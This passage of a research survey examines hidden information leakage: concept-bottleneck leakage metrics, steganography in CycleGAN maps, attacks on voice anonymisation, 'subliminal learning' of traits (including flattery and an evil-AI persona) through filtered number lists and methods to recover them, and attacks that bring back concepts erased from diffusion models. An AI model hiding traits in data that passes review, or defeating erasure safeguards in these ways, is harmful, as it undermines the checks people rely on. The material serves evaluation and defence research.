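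The estimates generally fell as b increased, but more clearly with some kinds of classifier than others. XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, gave the steadiest decline. A neural network with one hidden layer did reasonably well when there was little noise but became erratic with more. Random forests, which average many decision trees, were the least reliable. They often gave low estimates that hardly changed with the real amount of leakage, especially on small or noisy datasets. A tester who used only a random forest could have concluded that a very leaky model and a nearly clean one leaked about the same amount.

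Some estimates were negative, mostly those from random forests. True leakage can't be negative, because also knowing the encoder's values can't increase the average uncertainty about the label. But the estimate is the difference between two losses, each too high by an unknown amount, so it can fall below zero. Suppose the true uncertainty about the label is 1.50 bits given the concepts alone and 1.40 bits given the encoder's values as well, so the leakage is 0.10 bits. If the first classifier has a loss of 1.55 and the second a loss of 1.70, the estimate is −0.15. The second classifier is harder to train because it has twice as many inputs. With 200 concepts and 500 examples, it has 400 inputs and only 350 training examples.

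The estimate can also be too high. If the first classifier's loss is 1.70 and the second's is 1.45, the estimate is 0.25 bits, more than twice the true leakage. So unlike Fano's inequality, this method doesn't even give a lower bound. A poor classifier for the true concepts inflates the estimate, even if the classifier for the encoder's values is good.

Makonnen and colleagues attribute the negative values to noise and the small number of runs, and argue that the general trend still makes the measure valid. They say that all of these values came from the smallest dataset, but they label that setting d = 500, which in their notation is the number of features, so it isn't clear whether the dataset size or the number of features was responsible. In either case, an equally large error would go unnoticed if the estimate stayed positive. The measure is more convincing for ranking models with the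 same classifier and data than for stating how many bits a model leaks.

Parisini and colleagues avoid training classifiers. They estimate mutual information from the distances between neighbouring data points, and calculate two scores. The first, concepts-task leakage, is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y)).

It measures how much more the encoder's value for concept i reveals about the label than the true concept does, as a share of the label's entropy. The second, interconcept leakage, measures how much more two of the encoder's values reveal about each other than the true concepts do:

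ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

Both scores replace negative differences with zero. Parisini and colleagues explain that a negative difference means the model has learned the concept badly, not that it leaks. But estimation error can also make a difference negative, and replacing that difference with zero hides the error.

The researchers tested both scores on models with hard values whose head was trained only on true concepts, which they regard as free of leakage by construction. Both scores were close to zero. The researchers also computed an older measure, the oracle impurity score, by training a small network for every pair of concepts to predict one from the encoder's value for the other. This score was well above zero for the same models, sometimes as high as for models that leaked a great deal, and it varied widely across repeated measurements.

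Zero is only approximately the right answer for hard values. Makonnen and colleagues note that Mahinpei and others also found leakage with hard values, though less of it. The encoder's mistakes can cause this leakage. Suppose an encoder misses the red wings of 10% of red-winged birds, and all of these birds belong to one species. Anyone who knows the true concept can then identify the species from the encoder's mistake. A head trained only on true concepts can't have learned to do this, but an attacker could.

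Parisini and colleagues also compared their leakage scores with the accuracy a model loses when a user corrects its concepts. In one pair of models, both predicted the concepts and the label with 100.0% accuracy. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model did as well as a head trained on true concepts, while the other's accuracy was 67 points lower. The leakage scores distinguished the two models. Across eight datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, compared with −0.06 to 0.82 for the oracle impurity score.

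The two scores can still miss a leak, because they are computed from only one or two concepts at a time. If the encoder hid the label in tiny offsets to two concept values, using the same pattern as the XOR code, both scores would be zero. Makonnen and colleagues' formula would give a full bit of leakage, if their classifier could learn the pattern. In the concepts-task score, leaked information can also be cancelled out when a concept value loses an equal amount of its own information about the label.

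### Shuffled concepts

Making the concepts meaningless also gives a test with a known answer. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) shuffled the concept labels between all the training images and retrained each model. A photograph of a rose might then have the concept labels of a lorry. The shuffled labels are as common as before and occur in the same combinations, but they carry no information about the image or its class. A model that really depends on its concepts should therefore do no better than chance.

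Park's own model sorts images into groups with typical combinations of concepts, so that correcting one concept also updates the others. Park tested whether these links between concepts might cause new leakage, using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 892 concepts that a language model proposed.

| Model | Accuracy with shuffled concepts (chance: 1.0%) |
|---|---|
| Park's latent class model | 1.0% |
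| Hard concept bottleneck | 1.0% |
| Stochastic concept bottleneck | 5.0% |
| Label-free concept bottleneck | 65.3% |

The label-free model learns its concepts from CLIP's image–text scores, and its head receives 892 continuous values. Its accuracy with the correct concepts was 64.8%, so shuffling them did not reduce it. When the model identifies a rose and lists "petals" as a reason, the name "petals" contributes nothing to its accuracy, because the values give the head plenty of information about the image whatever they are called.

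A second test supports this. Park revealed the true values of 50 randomly chosen concepts to each model trained on correct labels. Accuracy fell from 64.8% to 61.2% for the label-free model, but rose from 62.0% to 64.0% for the hard model and from 65.5% to 67.5% for Park's model.

A high score on shuffled concepts is strong evidence of leakage, but chance accuracy is weaker evidence that there is none, because the test trains a new model that may behave differently from the one in use. When the concept labels are random, an encoder can do no better on them than give every image the same values, which leaves little room for other information. With real labels, the values vary from image to image, and the encoder's mistakes can depend on the class, as in the example of the red wings. Park's result shows that modelling links between concepts didn't open an obvious route for leakage, but it doesn't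 show that the original model has no leakage.

### Whether leakage is always harmful

Most researchers in this field treat any leakage as a defect. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. If the model encodes its prediction about spread in the value for the tumour's appearance, a doctor can't check that prediction, and correcting the appearance value may change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to appearance.

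*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. For example, a model that must recognise reptiles without the concept "scales" will either do badly or get the missing information some other way. The paper calls leakage benign if the extra part of the representation holds everything about the label that the listed concepts leave out, and the information about each listed concept stays in the component that a user changes when correcting that concept.

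The main evidence is a comparison of two models on photographs of 200 bird species with only 22 concepts. The strict model used the concepts alone, and the second also used 500 unnamed values. Espinosa Zarlenga trained the second model partly on examples with all the concepts corrected, so that it would learn to respond to corrections. It identified 73.3% of the birds, against 47.6% for the strict model, and predicted the concepts about equally well. Correcting concepts also improved its predictions. On average, 4.3 of the second model's five most heavily weighted inputs for each species were also among the strict model's top five. Two strict models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5. When the second model was trained without corrected concepts, its overlap with the strict model was 2.0.

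This is good evidence that a model can leak and still respond sensibly to corrections, but it is less convincing as a defence of the model's explanations. On at least a quarter of all the photographs, the leaky model was right and the strict one was wrong, and a user who saw only the 22 concepts would often not have known why the leaky model got the right answer. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but replies that a strict model explains no more and makes many more mistakes. That is a fair reply when accuracy matters most, but it doesn't help the doctor in Parisini and colleagues' example, who needs to know what the recommendation depends on.

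The two conditions also don't guarantee that corrections are safe. Suppose the label always equals a single concept, and the encoder gets that concept wrong in 10% of cases, equally often in each direction. One extra value is 1 exactly when the encoder is wrong, and the head reverses the concept when that value is 1, so the model's prediction is always right. If a user corrects a mistake, the extra value is still 1, so the head reverses the corrected concept and the prediction becomes wrong. Correcting every mistake lowers accuracy from 100% to 90%, although both of Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions hold exactly.

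In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove more generally that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when the second condition holds exactly and the first holds as closely as one likes. Part of this was already conceded in the 2026 defence, which states that no property of the representation alone can ensure that corrections help, because their effect also depends on the head.

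Training on fully corrected concepts would remove the fault in the example above, but users rarely correct everything. Verghese and colleagues tested partial correction on the bird photographs, using 80 different lists of 50 concepts and correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. For models trained on fully corrected concepts, correcting all 50 slightly reduced the average error. But in 91.2% of the orders, the partly corrected model at some point did worse than with no corrections. Adding a training penalty for corrections that increase the error reduced this to 51.4%, with almost no change in accuracy.

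The harm was frequent but small. At its worst point, the loss rose by an average of 0.0054 before the additional penalty and 0.0004 with it. Increases this small hardly matter for naming birds, but they are averages over many photographs and may include individual cases in which a correct intervention turns a right answer into a wrong one.

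## Information hidden in generated speech, images and text

In the bottleneck models, the leaked information was in the decimals of a few concept values, but an image can hold far more. A program can hide 24 kilobytes of data in a 256 × 256 colour image by setting the last binary digit of each of its 196,608 values, which changes no value by more than one level out of 256. A person would not notice the change, and a classifier that names objects would most likely give the same label as before. Speech and text can also carry hidden information, and in all three media researchers have recovered information from output that passed the obvious test.

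### A photograph hidden in a map

CycleGAN, which Zhu and others introduced in 2017, translates between two kinds of image without needing matched pairs. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and another, G, turns a map y into a photograph. Two discriminators push the maps and photographs to look real. A further term, the cycle-consistency loss, penalises any difference between an image and its round trip through both networks:

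‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖.

The designers hoped that this would make the map show what is in the photograph, with roads where there are roads.

A map leaves out details such as roof colours and single trees, so many photographs share one correct map. An ordinary map therefore doesn't give G, which turns maps back into photographs, enough information to reconstruct those details. The loss is lower if F, which turns photographs into maps, encodes the details in a form that G can decode and the map discriminator doesn't penalise. Training changes F and G together to reduce this loss, so F gets better at encoding the hidden details as G gets better at decoding them. Real maps contain no such signal, so a perfect discriminator would have used it to identify the generated maps, but the trained discriminator evidently failed to do so.

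Chu and colleagues noticed the effect in a photograph from outside the training data, which showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof looked solid grey on the generated map, but G put the dots back in the right places. G receives only the map, so the map must have contained their positions. The same thing happened with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other datasets. When they raised the local contrast of a generated map, a fine texture appeared in areas that had looked blank. A real map treated the same way showed none.

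They then damaged the maps to locate the information. Random noise with a standard deviation of only 3 levels out of 256 changed the reconstructed photographs almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the maps as JPEGs destroyed the reconstructions, while noise that varied smoothly across neighbouring pixels had little effect. Most of the information was therefore in a faint, fine-grained signal.

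In another experiment, they supplied the hidden detail themselves. They edited a tree into a grass field at two different places, ran F on each edited photograph, and recorded how the map changed. When they added both changes to the original map, G generated both trees. Adding one of these changes to the map of an entirely different photograph didn't always produce a tree, so the code depends partly on the map it is added to.

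A tester can easily miss a signal this fragile. Someone who collects the maps as JPEGs and trains a new attacker on them may find nothing, although the original files contain most of a photograph. That result would hold for users who only ever receive JPEGs, but not for anyone with the original files. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) uses this fragility by adding a filter that removes the finest detail from CycleGAN images of cell nuclei. A network that learned to outline nuclei from the filtered images did better on two public datasets. The improvement suggests that the hidden signal had been harmful, but it doesn't measure how much information remained in the coarser detail.

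### Disguised voices

A voice anonymisation system tries to remove one concept, the speaker's identity, from a recording. It re-synthesises the speech in a different voice and tries to keep the words, and often the emotion, unchanged. The organisers of the VoicePrivacy Challenge have compared such systems in public competitions since 2020. In the first competition, human listeners judged that the anonymised recordings sounded much less like the original speaker than unaltered recordings of that speaker did.

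The main test uses a speaker verifier, a program that scores how likely two recordings are to come from the same person. One recording has been anonymised, and the attacker knows who is speaking in the other. The verifier reports a match when the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold causes more missed matches and fewer false ones. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the missed-match rate equals the false-match rate. It is 0% for a perfect verifier and 50% for guessing, so a higher figure means better protection.

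*The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021) compares three attackers. On original speech the error rate was 3.29%.

| What the verifier was trained on | Recordings of known speakers | Error rate on anonymised speech |
|---|---|---|
| Original speech | Original | Above 50% for several systems |
| Original speech | Anonymised | 37.79% for the best system, 3.75% for one called K2 |
| Anonymised speech | Anonymised | Lower again for all six systems tested |

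K2's error rate in the first row was above 50%, which on its own would suggest nearly perfect protection. In 2020 the systems gave all of a speaker's recordings the same new voice. K2's new voices sounded very different from the originals, but it drew them from the small group of test speakers, and the verifier could usually tell two people's new voices apart. The attacker only had to run the known recordings through K2 and compare the disguised voices. Retraining the verifier on anonymised speech, which is equivalent to training a new attacker on a frozen encoder, made the attack more effective against every system. The organisers concluded that a verifier trained on original speech gives "a false impression of protection".

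Testing with a weak attacker also can't show which anonymisation system is better. In *Anonymizing Speech with Generative Adversarial Networks to Preserve Speaker Privacy* (2022), the 2020 baseline and three newer methods all had error rates between 47% and 59% when the attacker used original recordings. The newer methods clearly beat the baseline only when the attacker anonymised the known recordings too.

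*The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2024 competition, by which time the retrained verifier was the standard attacker. The rules required each system either to choose a new voice separately for every recording or to use one voice for everybody, which ruled out K2's kind of consistent disguise. Against six of the 36 submitted systems, the attacker's error rate was still at least 40%, compared with 4.6% on original speech. The highest rate, 49.5%, was for a system that transcribes the recording and has a speech synthesiser read out the text. This removes almost everything except the words, including the emotion. A classifier's average recall over four emotions fell from 71% to 30.6%, where guessing would give 25%.

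The organisers then invited other teams to attack seven of these systems, including four of the six with the highest error rates. The attackers had anonymised training data, a description of each system and, where available, its software. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 teams submitted results and that the best attackers' error rates were 7 to 18 percentage points (25% to 44%) lower than those of a verifier already retrained on each system's output. For six of the seven systems, the best attacker came from a team that adapted a pretrained verifier to the anonymised speech.

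The standard attacker may have underestimated the leak from one of the systems, T10-2. Its developers hadn't fully followed the rules for anonymising the verifier's training data, and the organisers warn that such a mismatch can weaken the attacker and make the system look safer than it is. *Attacking Voice Anonymization Systems with Augmented Feature and Speaker Identity Difference* (2024) reports a stronger attacker that lowered the error rate on T10-2 from 41.10% to 32.23%. If same-speaker and different-speaker pairs are equally common, Fano's inequality implies that these error rates correspond to leaks of at least 0.023 and 0.093 bits per pair. The recordings were the same, so this lower bound rose fourfold only because the attacker improved.

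Tomashenko and colleagues conclude that the 2024 results overestimated the protection, but that the best systems still offer a moderate amount, with error rates above 25% against every attacker so far. Those rates are for a single anonymised recording. Someone who knows that many recordings come from the same person could combine the scores, as with pooled pictures. The systems also ranked differently against the stronger attackers, so the earlier test had misjudged which were safest as well as how safe they were.

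An attacker can use a speaker's words as well as traces of their voice. One team trained its attacker on text alone. The test recordings come from audiobooks, and two passages read by one person may well come from the same book, so the vocabulary could link them even if the anonymiser removed every trace of the voice. An anonymiser that has to keep the words can't prevent this.

An average error rate also hides differences between people. One 2024 system had an error rate of 34% for women and 20% for men. *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* (2026) found few speakers who were consistently easy or hard to identify, because the risk to each person depended strongly on the attacker and the anonymiser, so a speaker whom one verifier fails to identify may still be identified by another.

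The 2026 competition uses a stronger attacker, pretrained on a large amount of speech converted from one voice to another. Its error rates can't be compared directly with those from 2024, and *LiveAnon* (2026) reports the two separately. *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (2026) describes a defence that adds a perturbation to anonymised speech. The perturbation makes verifiers fail, often with the ideal error rate of 50%, even when the attacker knows about it and tries to remove it. The paper warns that protection may appear strong because the attacker is weak. This seems to apply to its own defence too, since a perturbation that misleads some verifiers may leave the speaker's identity in the recording for a different verifier to find.

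### Preferences carried by number sequences

In 2025 Cloud and others reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a language model, the teacher, standing instructions (a system prompt) to love an animal such as the owl. They then had it continue lists of random numbers and discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers. When they trained a copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, it often began to name the owl as its favourite animal.

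The lists look clean to a person and pass a word filter. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and others also asked other language models to judge the data, and put examples in a model's prompt instead of training on them. Neither method identified the animal, but training a student model did, so the student can be used to probe the data.

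In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained student models with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and learns a small adapter to add to them. The adapter's rank limits how many independent directions each weight matrix can change in. The researchers measured how often a student's answers contained the name of the teacher model's preferred animal, which is an unreliable probe. For "wolf", the rate was 8.9% before training.

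| Adapter rank | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers containing "wolf" | 1.0% | 9.1% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

A tester who used rank 2 would have seen "wolf" less often than before training, and one who used rank 4 would have seen hardly any change. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. The best rank also varied by animal. The effect was strongest at rank 8 for "cat" and at rank 64 for "eagle", while "dolphin" never appeared more often than before training.

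The wording of the prompt matters even more. One rank-8 student was trained under a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. It named the wolf in 97.9% of answers when tested with the same prompt, and in 0.9% when the prompt called it Qwen. Nief and colleagues traced much of the effect to the adapter's action on words that appear in both training and testing, such as the model's name. Scoring can also hide the effect, because students trained on the wolf data often answered "wolverine", which doesn't contain the string "wolf".

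Different teams have also reached opposite results with the same model. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1. Hadley and Gultepe tuned the training settings for their own version of the experiment and used 30,000 number lists instead of 10,000. Their Llama 3.1 8B students named the target animal almost every time. When a student learns nothing, the reason may therefore be how it was trained more than the data.

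### Searching for the teacher's prompt

If a prompt created the preference, a tester can look for that prompt directly. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, keep the model's weights fixed and search for the system prompt s under which the model best predicts the teacher's answers. Averaged over the teacher's outputs, the loss is

L(s) = H + D(s).

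H is the entropy of the teacher's answers, which doesn't depend on s. D(s) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the distribution of answers under s differs from the teacher's. It is never negative and is zero when s is the teacher's own prompt, so no prompt can do better than that one. Hu and colleagues prove that under mild conditions no other prompt does equally well. The proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered data. Real datasets are finite and filtered, and nobody can try every possible prompt, so in practice the most one can hope for is a prompt close to the teacher's.

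Their method, SALVE, begins with a "soft prompt" of 128 vectors that don't have to correspond to words. It adjusts these vectors by gradient descent until the model predicts the number lists well. It then puts the vectors where the system prompt would go and instructs the model to repeat its system prompt. The answers are sometimes generic, so SALVE builds the text a sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, it samples 16 continuations of each of the four best drafts. It tests each new draft as a system prompt on 256 training examples and keeps the four with the lowest loss.

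Hu and colleagues compared SALVE with other ways of searching for text. They used number lists from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and did five runs per animal.

| System prompt | Loss on held-out number lists | Runs that named the animal |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own | 0.410 | – |
| The model's default | 0.516 | – |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 |
| LARGO, an earlier soft-prompt method | 0.445 | 17 of 20 |
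| GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 |
| PGD | 0.461 | 0 of 20 |
| GCG | 0.470 | 0 of 20 |
| Four other text-search methods | 0.511 to 0.558 | 0 of 20 each |

The number lists clearly depend on the teacher's prompt, because that prompt predicts new lists much better than the default does. GBDA, which adjusts probabilities over words, closed 60% of this gap but still produced only gibberish. A tester looking for a recovered prompt that mentioned an animal would have found none in 140 runs across seven methods. From the loss, the tester could have inferred that the lists contained some regularity the default prompt did not capture, but not that it involved cats. Another method, LARGO, named the animal in 17 runs, although its loss was only 0.007 lower than GBDA's.

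Several of the seven methods recovered related prompts in a separate experiment, where the teacher's instruction was plain to see in its answers. Their failure to detect the hidden signal here therefore doesn't mean that the methods were simply broken.

SALVE also helps explain why some students learn nothing. Hu and colleagues generated datasets with four models and trained a student of each. The two Llama 3 students barely changed, but SALVE recovered prompts naming the animal from their data too, so the information was there and ordinary training had failed to pick it up. The Llama students did acquire the preference when the researchers added 16 random tokens to the system prompt, or trained only the embedding matrix, which turns each token into a vector. The embedding result suggests that adapters aren't essential to subliminal learning, although the title of Nief and colleagues' paper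 implies they are.

### Recovering a trait from changes in weights

In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) look for the trait in the students' weights. Their method, STIFLE, needs several datasets from one teacher, each for a different task. It trains a separate student on each dataset and records how the student's weights change. A preference that the teacher shows across all tasks should change every student's weights in much the same way, whereas the changes from learning each task's skills should vary.

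STIFLE estimates the direction of the trait as

û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄,

where Δ̄ is the average weight change and S is the covariance matrix of the changes across tasks. Suppose that the changes have just two independent components. The trait component averages 1 with a variance of 0.01, and a skill component averages 3 with a variance of 4. The average change points mostly towards the skill. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 0.75 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely towards the trait. Egan and colleagues prove that the estimate is accurate if the trait is much more consistent than any skill and varies independently of the skills, and if changes peculiar to one task cancel out on average.

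They tested STIFLE on ten tasks, including number lists, computer code, lists of names and news summaries. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine and removed it from the student trained on that task. When they removed the right amount, the animal preference disappeared and the student did its task about as well as before.

To identify an unknown trait, they subtracted far more of the direction than training had added, which moves the student back past its starting point. When they subtracted about five to eight times the original amount, students mentioned the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. Students also mentioned it when asked for their least favourite animal, so the direction seems to represent the animal itself as much as a liking for it. Beyond that range, the output became incoherent.

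STIFLE always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, and a person has to judge what amplifying it does. All the experiments used one model, rank-8 adapters and the same trait prompt for every task. A preference that the teacher shows only in certain situations might be too inconsistent for the method to find.

### Which model can recover the signal

The hidden copy in CycleGAN's maps was made for one particular decoder. Similarly, subliminal learning through number lists works most reliably when the teacher and student start from the same weights. Hadley and Gultepe argue that the number patterns have no meaning and come from accidental connections inside the model, which only a near-identical copy shares. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should have weakened the effect if the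 patterns depended on meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives, but the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. Earlier studies had found that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing a teacher's text destroys the signal, much as JPEG compression destroyed the one in the maps.

Even with the right model, the result depends on what the tester measures. Hadley and Gultepe created some of their teachers by adding a vector for the animal to the model's activations. They then fed the number lists these teachers generated to the original model. The model's average activations showed no sign of that vector, but its average gradients correlated with it. The test used only these steered teachers, so it may not work when the preference comes from a prompt.

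For some data, the original model isn't necessary. Hu and colleagues started with 740,000 existing pairs of answers in which one answer is marked as better. They used a small model to select the 25,000 pairs whose preferred answer gained most from a prompt demanding flattery, and did the same with a prompt describing an evil AI. The selected pairs looked ordinary. The researchers then ran SALVE on five models, four of them unrelated to the one that made the selection. For almost all of the five, at least one of three runs recovered a prompt that described the trait. On randomly selected pairs, SALVE nearly always returned generic prompts. The recovered prompts still need careful reading, because the model that writes them can make up details, such as a remark about carbohydrates in a prompt about flattery.

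Experimenters planted nearly all the hidden traits studied in text, whereas nobody planted the signal in CycleGAN's maps or the speakers' identities in anonymised speech. Hu and colleagues studied only datasets built to carry such an effect, and Egan and colleagues gave their teacher models the preferences that STIFLE later found. These experiments show that clean-looking text can carry a trait, and that some methods recover it when others fail. They do not estimate how often ordinary training data carries one, though Hu and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 that have begun to find similar effects in data that was not designed to produce them.

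## Recovering erased concepts through prompts, partial images and noise

A model may still be able to draw an erased concept even if its ordinary pictures show no trace of it. Researchers look for this remaining ability with recovery tests, which give the edited model an input found by a search, part of a picture, a half-finished generation or extra noise.

### How a diffusion model draws, and how erasure changes it

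A diffusion model learns to draw by learning to remove noise. Each training step mixes a picture x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε.

The mixture x_t is almost the clean picture when α_t is close to 1 and almost pure noise when α_t is close to 0. The network takes the mixture, the step number t and the caption c as input and predicts the noise ε. Its loss is ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖², where ε_θ is the prediction.

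To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise, called the seed, and removes noise in about 50 steps. Stable Diffusion does this in a compressed form, using 16,384 numbers from the seed through the last step, and a decoder then turns the result into a picture of 512 by 512 pixels.

A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. The network's cross-attention layers multiply these vectors by learned matrices and let each part of the picture use the result. At every step, the program predicts the noise with and without the prompt, then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. This is called guidance, and it pushes the picture towards the prompt.

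Bui (2025), in *Erasing Concepts*, divides erasure methods into two families. Attention-based methods change the matrices that process the prompt. One of them, UCE, replaces an original matrix W₀ with the W that minimises

Σ ‖Wc − v‖² + Σ ‖Wc′ − W₀c′‖².

The first sum is over the concepts to erase, and v is the original matrix's output for a harmless replacement. The second sum is over the concepts to keep. After the edit, the matrix gives nearly the same output for "dog" as for the replacement, but the layers that turn these outputs into pictures are unchanged.

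Output-based methods erase a concept by training the network to change its noise predictions. ESD (Gandikota et al., 2023) reverses the sign of the original model's guidance towards the concept and trains the edited model to match the result, so that it steers away from the concept.

### Steering away and destroying

Bayes' rule separates two things that an edit could change. For a picture x and a prompt c,

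log p(x|c) = log p(x) + log p(c|x) − log p(c).

The term log p(x) measures how plausible the picture is whatever the prompt, and log p(c|x) measures how well it fits the prompt. Lu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of method. Guidance-based avoidance interferes with guidance, which is the fit to the prompt, and so steers the model away from dogs, for example. Destruction-based removal makes pictures of the concept less likely under any prompt, which destroys the model's ability to draw dogs.

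A recovery test should distinguish a model that only steers away from an erased concept, such as dogs, from one that has lost the ability to draw it. The first should draw a dog when something other than the erased word leads it there, while the second should fail whatever help it is given. The two should also differ in what they draw instead. If guidance still works but dogs have become implausible, the model should consistently draw something similar and plausible. If guidance no longer works for the erased word, the replacements should vary as much as pictures drawn without a prompt.

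### Seven methods under different kinds of help

Lu and colleagues applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased ten objects, including churches, parachutes and English springers, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol.

UCE and RECE rewrite the cross-attention matrices directly. RECE then looks for text vectors that still bring the concept back, removes those too, and repeats. ESD-x fine-tunes only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u fine-tunes the network more widely. Gradient ascent trains on pictures of the concept with the usual loss reversed, so the model gets worse at denoising them. The task vector method first trains a copy of the model to draw the concept better, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for inputs that restore the concept and trains the model against them.

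Two of the tests keep the edited model frozen and search for an input that recovers the concept. Textual inversion uses 100 images of the concept to learn a vector for a made-up word, and the vector need not match any real word. UnlearnDiffAtk searches among tokens that a user could type. In the completion test, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model runs the rest. The noise test uses an ordinary prompt but adds extra random noise after each step, so the image can move further from the path the edited model would otherwise take.

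The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier's top prediction was the erased object. For the unedited model, this share was 78.0%.

| Test | Gradient ascent | UCE | ESD-x | ESD-u | Task vector | STEREO | RECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 0.6% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Textual inversion | 0.6% | 71.2% | 65.9% | 31.8% | 6.2% | 6.3% | 58.2% |
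| UnlearnDiffAtk | 6.5% | 26.8% | 21.0% | 16.6% | 10.3% | 3.7% | 7.2% |
| Completion after 5 steps | 1.1% | 42.7% | 37.8% | 32.5% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 36.5% |
| Completion after 10 steps | 3.2% | 62.1% | 54.8% | 36.9% | 6.1% | 21.2% | 45.4% |
| Added noise | 2.7% | 21.9% | 30.7% | 27.7% | 11.0% | 1.1% | 13.0% |

All seven methods look successful with ordinary prompts, with results within 4.4 points of each other, but their results range from 0.6% to 71.2% with textual inversion.

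RECE's results depended heavily on the search method. The erased concept came back 4.0% of the time with ordinary prompts and 7.2% with UnlearnDiffAtk, so a tester who ran only those two would have called RECE robust. With textual inversion, it came back 58.2% of the time. One likely reason is that a search over arbitrary vectors has far more options than a search over existing text. UnlearnDiffAtk also needed so much computation that Lu and colleagues ran it on 30 prompts per concept, compared with 100 for other tests.

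STEREO withstood both searches, which recovered the erased concept only 6.3% and 3.7% of the time. This is not very surprising, because STEREO's training uses the same kind of search. When the original model did the first ten steps and STEREO finished the image, the concept appeared 21.2% of the time. When the original model did only five steps, the concept appeared 3.2% of the time, so testing only that earlier handover would have missed the weakness, as both searches did.

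No test was strongest against every erasure method. Textual inversion recovered the most from UCE, ESD-x and RECE, and completion after ten steps recovered the most from ESD-u and STEREO. UnlearnDiffAtk was the most effective against gradient ascent, where textual inversion recovered no more than ordinary prompts. Added noise was narrowly the most effective against the task vector method. It also produced a church in some attempts where textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk had both failed.

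A half-finished picture gives the edited model some information about the concept, but not enough on its own to complete the object. The models edited by gradient ascent and task vectors received the same kind of start after ten steps and completed the object only 3.2% and 6.1% of the time, compared with 62.1% for UCE's model. Most of UCE's completions therefore depended on something the other two models could no longer supply. Completion is a diagnostic test rather than a realistic threat, since anyone who has the original model can use it to draw the whole picture.

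In the noise test, Lu and colleagues generated 24 pictures per prompt with different noise settings and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the concept. Extra attempts alone raise the chance of success. A model that draws the object in 1% of independent attempts will draw it at least once in 24 attempts 21% of the time. ESD-u scored 1.0% with ordinary prompts and 27.7% in the noise test, and some of that rise may come from the extra attempts. A fair comparison would give ordinary prompts 24 attempts as well.

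However, noise does seem to matter in its own right. The erased objects almost never appeared with the standard sampler that Lu and colleagues used, which adds no randomness after the seed. With two common samplers that add some noise at each step, they appeared between 13.0% and 20.6% of the time for UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u. Many users choose such samplers for ordinary reasons, so the sampler belongs in any report of how well a concept has been erased.

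Lu and colleagues also tested inpainting, in which the model fills a hole in a picture of the concept. The classifier identified the erased object in 61.7% to 69.1% of the completed pictures, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model. These figures are nearly useless as evidence of recovery, because the hole covered only 19% of the picture and the classifier was given the whole picture. It could probably have recognized a garbage truck, for example, from the original part alone.

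The CLIP scores are more informative because they cover only the filled area. They were 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for the task vector method and 22.7 for STEREO. The task vector model, which had resisted textual inversion, completed a recognisable *Starry Night*. ESD-u scored lower (23.9) than gradient ascent (24.8), although gradient ascent had resisted the tests in the table far better.

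On this evidence, UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u mostly steer the model away from the concept, and gradient ascent comes closest to destroying it. The replacement images fit this reading: as the edit grew stronger, gradient ascent and the task vector method tended to settle on one alternative, while the two ESD methods produced more varied images. Lu and colleagues note that this test can mislead, because a method that steers away can also produce consistent replacements. STEREO, RECE and the task vector method don't clearly belong to either group.

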